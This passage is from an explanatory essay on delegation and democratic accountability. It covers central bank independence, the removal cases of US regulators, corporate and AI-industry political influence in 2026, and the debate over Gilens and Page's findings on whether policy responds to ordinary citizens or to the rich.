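The economist Davide Romelli built an index that scores central bank laws from 0 to 1 on 42 criteria, such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank may lend to the government. The index covers 155 countries between 1923 and 2023. Legal independence rose sharply in the 1990s, when the Maastricht Treaty made it a condition of joining the euro and many post-communist countries wrote new banking laws. Reform slowed after the 2008 financial crisis but picked up again from about 2016. Romelli also found that countries were more likely to strengthen independence when they were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, so some may have acted as much to satisfy lenders as to limit their own control over monetary policy.

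In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence for central bank independence. In 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988, inflation was lower where central banks were more independent. It averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, which fits the prediction that extra inflation improves neither.

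Adam Posen replied that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have punished an inflationary government even without an independent central bank. The timing also raises doubts about whether independence lowers inflation, since British inflation had already fallen below 3% when the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favored positive results, but still found some effect after correcting for this.

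Judging by Turkey, a central bank's independence in practice matters more than its independence in law. Turkey's central bank had been legally independent since 2001, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan was mistaken about how interest rates work, whereas the model assumes a government that creates surprise inflation deliberately. Voters re-elected him in May 2023, and he then appointed officials who raised the rate to 50% within a year.

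Central bank independence probably helps keep inflation low, but the evidence does not show that it explains most of the fall in inflation since the 1980s. It also did not prevent the inflation of 2022, when prices rose by around 10% in both Britain and the euro area.

### Which decisions belong with experts

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the main defence of regulators who answer to no electoral majority. In *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems* (1999), he distinguished policies that can make everyone better off from policies that take from some people to give to others. He argued that independent experts may decide the first kind, such as safety standards for medicines, if they give reasons and courts can review their decisions, but that elected politicians should decide the second.

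Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected in 2006 that most regulation both benefits a country overall and leaves some people worse off. A stricter limit on factory emissions, for example, may benefit the country but close particular factories. Monetary policy also affects people unequally. After 2009 the Bank of England bought hundreds of billions of pounds of bonds to support the economy, which also raised the price of shares and other assets. The Bank reported in 2012 that the richest 5% of households held about 40% of the financial assets affected. It also argued that most people would have been worse off without the purchases. That may well be true, but no elected politician had decided who should gain most.

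Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if they can state a clear goal, public preferences about it are fairly stable, and they would struggle to stick to it themselves. The agency's tools should be known to work, and it should not make major choices about distribution or values. It must explain its decisions to a legislature that can scrutinize them, and politicians should settle in advance what happens in an emergency.

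Setting interest rates to meet an inflation target nearly satisfies Tucker's conditions. The FTC's work fits them less well because Congress never precisely defined "unfair". His test could therefore justify protecting central bankers from dismissal while leaving many regulators under ministers' direction.

Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller doubt that delegation removes politics at all. In *Depoliticisation: Principles, Tactics and Tools* (2006), they describe three tactics. With the institutional tactic, ministers hand a decision to a separate body, as Britain did with interest rates in 1997. With the rule-based tactic, they adopt a rule and say that it leaves them no choice. After Britain tied the pound to other European currencies in 1990, ministers could say that interest rates had to be set to maintain the link, until investors forced Britain to abandon it in September 1992. With the preference-shaping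 tactic, politicians persuade people that no choice exists, for example by saying that globalization rules out higher taxes.

In each case somebody still makes a political choice, so Flinders and Buller prefer to say that politics moves to another arena. The tactics differ in how much power politicians give up. A chancellor who hands control of interest rates to a central bank can no longer cut them before an election, whereas one who merely blames globalization can still raise taxes.

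### One interest-rate decision

On 17 September 2025 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 4% and 4.25%. President Trump had been demanding a much larger cut. Elected politicians could influence the decision in several ways, but could not order it.

Since 1977, Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed itself chose its 2% inflation target in 2012. In September 2025 inflation was near 3% and the job market was weakening, so the Fed had reason to raise rates to curb inflation and reason to cut them to support employment. The law does not specify how to weigh these two goals, so Congress has in effect let the Fed choose the weight, λ.

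Twelve people voted on the Federal Reserve's interest rate: seven governors and the heads of five regional Federal Reserve banks. The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them for terms of up to 14 years, so a governor can outlast three presidents, whereas a technocratic cabinet falls when parliament withdraws its support. The regional banks' directors choose their heads with the governors' approval. Two days before the vote, the Senate had confirmed Stephen Miran, Trump's economic adviser, as a governor by 48 votes to 47. He voted for a cut of half a point, and the other eleven outvoted him.

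*Budget.* The Fed covers its costs from its own income, so Congress cannot threaten to withhold next year's money.

Congress could change the Fed's goals or powers by law, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In Britain, the chancellor sets the inflation target, and the Treasury can take over interest rates in extreme circumstances if Parliament agrees, though it never has. The European Central Bank is the hardest to overrule because its mandate is in a treaty that all 27 EU governments would have to agree to change.

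Lisa Cook, one of the governors who voted in September, could do so only because judges had blocked her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Cook said the dispute was really about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*).

### The American removal cases

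In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, a forerunner of the Federal Reserve, and won re-election that autumn after campaigning against the bank. The election gave voters a clear say in taking back a delegated power. Later Congresses made regulators harder for voters to influence by allowing presidents to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this limit for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

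Trump challenged these protections soon after returning to office in January 2025. He dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One was Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct.

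In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. They held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone leading an agency that exercises it. The FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Dozens of other commissions have similar powers, so their members have probably lost their protection from dismissal too.

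The same day, five justices ruled in Cook's favor. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The Supreme Court upheld the protection for Fed governors because the country's early national banks had also been independent of the president. It kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continued, finding that Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out that the Court left room for another attempt because it did not fully define sufficient "cause". By early August the White House had demanded that Cook respond to the allegations and was going ahead with its effort to remove her, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

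The two rulings are hard to reconcile if accountability is what matters. Interest rates affect more voters than most FTC decisions do, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should escape presidential control. The inflation-bias argument is one answer that does not depend on the history of early American banks. A president facing an election has more to gain from a surprise rate cut than from a surprise rule about website consent. But regulators also make promises that politicians may want to break, such as a promise to apply competition law equally to a president's friends and opponents.

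### Presidents, Congress and voters

Roberts defended the *Slaughter* decision as a way to restore popular control. If the president directs every agency, he wrote, people know whom to blame for its failures, "and whom to fire". The argument is serious because few voters could have named an FTC commissioner, and none could vote one out. A president who campaigned on a different approach to mergers can now carry it out immediately, instead of waiting years for commissioners' terms to end.

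However, the majority also argued that independent agencies had never been free of politics, because weakening the president's influence strengthens that of Congress. It cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the three dissenting justices. If the majority was right, voters already had some influence over the FTC through the members of Congress they elected. In that case, the ruling moved control from Congress to the president, and voters did not obviously gain.

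A presidential election gives voters only imprecise control over dozens of agencies. Suppose 70% of voters want a ban on hidden hotel fees and the president tells the FTC to drop it. Voters can punish the president only by also rejecting the president's policies on taxes, immigration and war, which most will care about more. A second-term president cannot run again. Even a commission that follows every presidential order may therefore be unresponsive to the public. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that neither she nor the majority knew for certain whether the change would make government more responsive.

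The president can now change a commission's direction by dismissing a few of its members, but Congress would find it much harder to take back the powers it gave that commission. As Justice Neil Gorsuch acknowledged, a president would probably veto a law that did so. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress's delegation has proved reversible, but the power has gone to the president instead of back to Congress.

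The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can also respond in other ways. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. These rules can stop a commission from doing what the president wants but cannot make it act, and a president can exploit them too. Trump's dismissal of a National Labor Relations Board member in January 2025 left the board one short of the three members it needed, so it could not decide cases for most of the year.

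Kettl (2026), in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power*, suggested that the ruling might be just the start of a broader reshaping of the executive branch. Turley (2026), in *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*, reported that within two weeks of the ruling Trump had removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission for failing to introduce voter identification and security measures. This small bipartisan body certifies voting machines and advises the states, and by law it needs three votes to act. The states still run elections, so the immediate effect on voters may be small. But Roberts's argument relies on voters being able to fire a president, so it weakens if presidents gain influence over the bodies that help run elections.

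## Firms gain political power

Governments often rely on private companies to advise on laws and help carry them out, but voters cannot fire the companies' directors. Crouch called the global firm the key institution of the post-democratic world.

Economists often recommend markets partly because markets separate economic power from political power. A baker who competes with a hundred others cannot dictate the law on bread. In *The Strange Non-Death of Neoliberalism* (2011), Crouch argued that this separation fails when a few giant firms dominate a market. Suppose a rule adds £1 a year to each of 60 million phone bills. Each customer has little reason to fight it, but the phone companies gain £60 million a year and can easily afford lobbyists to defend it. This lobbying power adds to the power investors have because they can move their money elsewhere.

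People also move between firms and government, a practice critics call the revolving door. Crouch told Carrigan that before the 2008 crisis, bankers who had passed through it in Washington designed financial policies to suit their firms. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen estimated that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

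Crouch thought the crisis made banks politically stronger, because governments had to rescue them, which showed how much governments depended on banks. But governments imposed rules that banks had lobbied hard against, including the American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and higher capital requirements.

### How contracting out costs the state its knowledge

Crouch's most original argument is that outsourcing public services makes governments dependent on firms. When a government pays a firm to run a service, its own staff gradually forget how to do the work. They then struggle to write a good contract, check the firm's invoices or judge its excuses, so they rely on the firm or on consultants for advice. Rival firms also lack experience, so few bid for the next contract. Crouch warned that government could become an "institutional idiot" whose moves better-informed companies anticipate.

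Electronic tagging in England and Wales shows most of these steps. Courts and prisons can order offenders to stay at home at certain hours and wear an ankle tag that raises an alarm if they leave. In 2005 the government gave new tagging contracts to two companies, G4S and Serco. It paid them for each day they monitored an order, and relied largely on the companies' own records to count the days. Contract managers noticed billing problems in 2008 but did nothing substantial about them.

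In 2013, while preparing to replace the contracts, the Ministry of Justice found that it had been paying the firms to monitor people who were back in prison, had left the country or had died. The firms repaid more than £170 million in settlements that also covered some smaller contracts. Subsidiaries of both firms later accepted responsibility for fraudulently hiding some of their tagging profits from the ministry, which might otherwise have demanded a lower price. Prosecutors failed to convict any executives.

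The ministry tried to regain control by designing a more advanced satellite tag and dividing the work among several suppliers. It had little experience of managing such a project, and the National Audit Office reported in 2017 that the programme was about five years late. Although the ministry had found that G4S and Serco had overcharged it, and had recovered the money, it hired G4S to supply the tags in 2017 and chose Serco to run the monitoring service in 2023. It fined Serco the following year for poor performance.

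In Crouch's account, the state loses knowledge when it outsources work, but here it never had that knowledge, because contractors had run tagging since it began. A government that once did the work itself may recover the knowledge more easily. Britain outsourced the supervision of lower-risk offenders in 2014 but returned it to the public probation service in 2021, and many of the staff moved back with it.

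### Access and success

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether money buys access to politicians in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. The group told 64 randomly chosen offices that the attendees would be campaign donors, and told the other 127 only that they would be constituents. Twelve of the 64 offices (19%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or a senior aide, compared with seven of the 127 (6%). The numbers are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but random assignment makes explanations other than the donor label unlikely.

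In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied whether lobbyists get what they want. They took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed those involved on every side, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten issues, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win.

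These findings are compatible, partly because getting a meeting does not guarantee influence. Baumgartner's team also found that rich and poor groups were often on the same side and that wealthy interests often opposed one another, so advantages in access could cancel out.

A large effect can also produce a weak correlation. Suppose legislators propose 200 bills that would hurt an industry. If 20 would pass without the industry's special access and 10 pass with it, access has halved the number of unwelcome laws but raised the industry's success rate only from 90% to 95%. If half of all industries had such access, the correlation between access and success would be about 0.1.

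Studies of lobbying can also miss past victories. If an industry won a tax exemption in 1985 and defended it in 1999, a study that began in 1999 would count the exemption as the status quo and miss the influence that created it. Baumgartner and his colleagues made this point themselves. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that firms can buy whatever new laws they like than against the idea that firms can keep what they have.

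Public attention also affects how much influence firms have. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper found that managers in several rich countries usually got their way on rules about company takeovers while voters ignored the subject and politicians relied on managers' expertise. That expertise had less influence once voters started to care.

### Wolin's inverted totalitarianism

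The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin made a much larger claim than Crouch. In *Democracy Incorporated* (2008), he argued that the United States was developing a system of "inverted totalitarianism", in which corporate and state power merge while citizens stay passive. In what he called managed democracy, elections continue to give governments legitimacy, but money, marketing and a narrow choice of candidates keep the results from threatening those in power.

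Wolin called the system "inverted" because it reaches for unlimited power by methods opposite to those of the Nazis, his main comparison.

| | Nazi Germany | Inverted totalitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Who dominates whom | The regime bends business to its aims | Corporations dominate the politicians who are supposed to regulate them |
| Citizens | Rallies, youth groups and constant demands for enthusiasm | Distracted and insecure people who leave politics to professionals |
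| Leader | Builds the system and is central to it | A product of the system, which can replace one leader with another |
| Elections | One party, with plebiscites to show unity | Real contests over a narrow range of policies |
| Opponents | Prison, exile or death | Mostly free to speak and easy to ignore |

Wolin's critics object most to the last row. Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) treats terror as the essence of totalitarian rule. A German who handed out opposition leaflets in 1943 could be beheaded for it, whereas an American who never votes can vote next time. Using one word for both systems hides the most important fact about each, and it could leave people without a stronger word if a government started imprisoning its opponents. Wolin acknowledged these differences and meant the comparison to apply to the concentration of power. The term "corporate domination"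 would have conveyed that without suggesting death camps, but it would probably have reached fewer readers.

Wolin's theory also needs evidence that could count against it. High turnout, as in recent American elections, might be such evidence, but Wolin, who died in 2015, could have replied that enthusiastic voters still choose from candidates whom donors have approved. He would have had more trouble explaining voters who repeatedly defeat large firms on matters those firms care about, officials who force a leading company to act against its interests, or a leader whose followers are more loyal to him than to his party. Donald Trump's rallies already fit the table's Nazi column better than Wolin's, at least on mobilization and the role of the leader.

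*Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) offers some statistical support for the view that concentrated wealth damages democracy. In the ten places with the most billionaires, democracy scores fell over the past decade as the number of billionaires rose. But many other things changed over those years, and the ten include China and Russia, where rulers have jailed or exiled tycoons. Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. Naudé suggests that fortunes made in digital technology do more harm than older industrial ones, but the evidence for this comes from very few countries.

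### AI companies in the 2026 elections

AI investors and companies put money into the American midterm elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single, light set of federal rules that would override stricter state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

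A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

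The two sides met in June in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

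Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But donors can get such a record by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

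Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was the roughly $5 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it went to press had records favorable to the AI industry. But Republicans in Congress support data centers much more than Democrats do, so some of this pattern could reflect a bad night for the party. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers.

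These defeats fit Culpepper's findings well and Wolin's argument poorly, but the money may still have influenced other politicians. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If the $8 million of advertising against Bores led another legislator to drop a bill, election results would not show that effect. Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which spent heavily in 2024. The following year, Congress passed a law the cryptocurrency industry wanted, though many legislators may already have favored it.

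### Companies draft, governments command

AI companies also work on legislation directly. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and AI companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

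An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that within days the company had promised to rewrite part of the bill.

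Legislators who have never built an AI model have good reason to ask companies for help, just as the Ministry of Justice relied on G4S and Serco to tell it whom they had tagged. The risk is similar, because a company that helps define "imminent risk" knows better than anyone in Congress which of its own models would meet the definition. The draft shows that Anthropic had access, but it is not a law, and the company made concessions once the public could read it.

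Four months earlier, the government had shown how much power it has over Anthropic. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. The order explicitly did not authorize compulsory licensing. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

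According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the government did not publish the directive. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, under what Bove called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

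OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. The think tank, which leans towards the Democrats, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president who alone decides who gets a model early could favor his own party or a company in which his family has invested.

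Officials forced Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, to withdraw its best products within hours, which is hard to reconcile with Wolin's claim that corporations dominate the state. Anthropic might have done better under a regulator that had to publish its reasons, so the case also weakens the argument in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that technology firms and populist leaders both gain when courts and regulators lose power.

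Voters gained little control from the government's victory. Congress had not passed a licensing law, and in October the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models the framework covers was undecided. Voters who thought the restrictions too strict or too lax had no published rule to object to.

The government can also use its contracts to pressure AI companies. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal purchasing can impose the licensing requirement that the executive order disclaims, because a company that wants to sell to the government has to accept its terms. The British government also had leverage as a buyer of tagging services, but it could not use it well until it found out what it was paying for.

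## Measuring whether the public still has influence

To find out who influences policy, political scientists compare what people told pollsters they wanted with what the government later did, across hundreds or thousands of proposals. Participation alone doesn't show influence, because a company may help draft a bill without changing the law, and a large voter turnout may also change nothing.

### Linking surveys to laws

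Researchers collect survey questions about specific policy changes, such as a higher minimum wage. They estimate what share of poor, middle-income and rich people favored each change, then search news reports and official records to see whether the government made it within a few years. If proposals with more support pass more often, policy seems to respond to opinion, and the slope of the relationship measures how strongly. For example, if 30% of proposals with 40% support pass, and 40% of those with 60% support pass, the chance of passing rises by an average of half a percentage point for each extra point of support.

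A correlation between a group's support for proposals and their adoption does not prove that the group has influence. If the poor and the rich mostly favor the same proposals, a government that listens only to the rich will appear to respond to both. This makes it hard to measure each group's influence separately.

### Gilens and Page

The most famous study of this kind, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), took 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from US national surveys between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. People at the 50th percentile of income represented average citizens, and people at the 90th represented economic elites. Critics usually call these groups "the middle" and "the rich", although a household at the 90th percentile made only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The data also covered the positions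 of 43 prominent interest groups and industries.

Their main result was a model in which all three compete to explain policy:

chance of adoption = a + 0.03M + 0.76R + 0.56G

Here a is a constant, M is the log odds of support among the middle, R is the same measure for the rich, and G is the balance of interest groups for and against. M, R and G all run from 0 to 1. On its own, M predicted policy well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When R and G were added to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero.

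With the rich and interest groups held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of passing whether few or most middle-income people favored it. The chance was 18% when 20% of the rich favored a proposal and 45% when 80% did. Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the effect of unions and other mass-membership groups, mainly because more of them took part.

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Several news outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not claim that, or that average citizens always lose. Average citizens often get the policies they want, without having influenced them, because the rich want them too. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence".

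The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what determines whether a proposal is adopted lies outside the model. The American system also makes any change difficult. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

### Who wins when the rich and the middle disagree

Support among middle-income people and the rich had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to errors that affected both estimates, and adjusted the figure to 0.78. Without the adjustment, their model gave implausible results, so the main finding depends on how well they estimated the errors.

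Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which middle-income citizens did have influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. The method's estimate was near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that a high correlation makes estimates less precise but does not bias them. He also pointed out that Bashir had discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets, and that middle-income citizens had unusually little influence in the ones he kept. Without this filter and one other questionable step, the method made this error in under 1% of trials. Gilens probably had the stronger argument here, but Bashir's other objection does not depend on the simulation.

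Gilens and Page wrote that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organized interests, "they generally lose". In their data, majorities of middle-income and rich Americans took opposite sides on just 185 proposals, and Bashir found that the middle-income majority got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same 185 cases in more detail.

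| Who favored the proposal | Proposals | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the middle | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 |
| Only the rich | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 |

If a group wins when its own proposal passes or the other group's fails, the rich won 98 times and the middle class 87. Branham and colleagues describe this as nearly a coin flip.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because most proposals fail and the middle more often wanted to leave things alone. Of the 185 proposals, 32% passed. If proposals had passed at that rate regardless of who wanted them, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. The rich therefore had a modest advantage in these cases, only just large enough to be statistically significant.

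Some of their victories moved policy to the left. For example, a majority of the rich supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, a majority of middle-income people opposed it, and the rich prevailed. The poor did worst. Of 70 proposals that only they favored, 13 passed, a slightly lower rate than for proposals that no group favored.

The political scientist Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). He argued that middle-income people are represented about as well as they would be if the government followed them and ignored the rich. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. Middle-income people support both policies more than the rich do, but both groups prefer school spending, so a government that followed either group would start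 there.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that a group's influence over policy differs from how well policy matches its preferences. He also denied that the match was close enough to satisfy people, in a passage that Enns quotes in *Reconsidering the Middle*. Enns answered that he had never claimed the middle was consistently satisfied. Gilens is right to distinguish influence from a match, because people who get what they want only while the rich agree with them have no protection if the rich change their minds.

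### Simpson's paradox

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) challenged the evidence that the middle class and the poor lack influence. Gilens had tried to separate the influence of different income groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns argued that this restriction produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

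The six kinds of proposal below are invented. In set A, support is always 20 points higher among the rich than among the poor, and in set B it is 20 points higher among the poor.

| Set | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| A | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 40% |

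Within each set, every extra point of support from either group is associated with a half-point higher chance of passing. When the sets are combined, average support is 50% in both groups, and the average share that pass is 40%. Calculating a group's slope means multiplying each row's distance from average support by its distance from the average share that pass, adding the six results, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances from average support. This gives 200 ÷ 2,200, or 0.09, for the poor and 1,400 ÷ 2,200, or 0.64, for the rich. A researcher who saw only the combined figures would conclude that the government almost entirely ignores the poor.

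The slopes differ because set A's proposals pass more often and tend to be among those the poor support least and the rich support most. Combining the sets therefore flattens the line for the poor and steepens the line for the rich.

Enns found that Gilens's method can show a gap in influence between the poor and the rich where none exists. On 723 proposals where the two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, Gilens had estimated an influence coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the rich. When Enns allowed the proposals that the rich liked more to have a higher average chance of passing, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. He also simulated data in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method returned −0.01 and 0.49.

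Other researchers had used the method to compare men with women and found that policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them. Enns showed that the same method also suggests that policy ignored both Democrats and independents. This is hard to believe, since Democrats controlled the House of Representatives for fourteen years of that period and the presidency for eight.

### What survives

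The corrected figures do not show that the poor have influence. When Enns constructed hypothetical data in which only the rich influenced policy, a corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the two groups' preferences were too similar to separate their influence. The example above has the same problem, since three very different governments would produce the same six results.

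| Whom the government heeds | Formula for the share that pass, in % |
|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 5 + 0.25 × poor support + 0.25 × rich support, plus 20 in set A |
| Only the rich | 10 + 0.5 × rich support, plus 10 in set A |
| Only the poor | 0.5 × poor support, plus 30 in set A |

All three formulas give proposals a higher chance of passing if the rich like them more than the poor do, and the real data show the same pattern. Among proposals with equal support from the poor, the odds of passing were about three times as high when the rich were more supportive than the poor as when they were less supportive. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested that proposals favored by the poor may pass less often because they face a harder political environment, such as more opposition from organized interests, rather than because politicians ignore the poor.

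Enns doubts that the bonus even benefits the rich. In 1986, 17% of the rich and 6% of the poor favored cutting Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, so a better chance of passing such cuts would have displeased most people in both groups. But his examples also include popular proposals. About 81% of the rich supported ending a tax penalty on married couples, and just as many supported aid for students who could not afford college. Among the poor, 52% supported the tax change and 94% supported the student aid. Proposals that the poor preferred were less likely to pass, which looks like a disadvantage for them even if the rich gained nothing from it.

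In a 2026 blog post about the new article, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns replied that people had taken the claim of no influence literally, and that if it were true, ordinary people could do nothing about it. Gilens and Page's own model, which covers all the proposals, does not reliably support the claim, because Enns found that its results change with the assumed size of the survey errors, which nobody can know exactly.

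Enns also found that policy follows the public as a whole, even after allowing for business groups. But public support for a proposal has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the rich, so this finding cannot show whether the government listens to everyone or mainly to the rich. The data therefore don't establish how much influence ordinary Americans have, but they do show that the rich had a modest edge in open disagreements and that proposals the poor preferred were less likely to pass.

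Neither side has measured the influence of the very rich. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together have earned enough to reach the 90th percentile in 2022. Gilens and Page defended using that percentile to represent the wealthy with a survey of 13 policy questions, in which the top 2% of earners had views much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. They inferred that the truly wealthy must have even more influence than their model found, but this does not follow, because people can share the opinions of the very rich without having their power.

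The views of the very rich can also differ sharply from everyone else's. In 2013, Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright reported on interviews with 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, most of them millionaires several times over. Only 35% agreed that the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. The sample is too small and too local for researchers to estimate influence over national policy, but ordinary surveys include too few very rich people even to show what they want.

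Surveys also miss issues that never reach the political agenda. Pollsters rarely ask about ideas that no prominent politician has raised, so if donors or investors keep an idea out of politics, the data will not show that anyone lost.

### Europe

If private campaign money were the main reason for the American pattern, the pattern should be much weaker in Europe, where parties depend more on state funding. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared public opinion and policy on about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries. Policy matched the preferences of the rich slightly more often than those of the poor. They tested four standard explanations for this difference, and none accounted for it.

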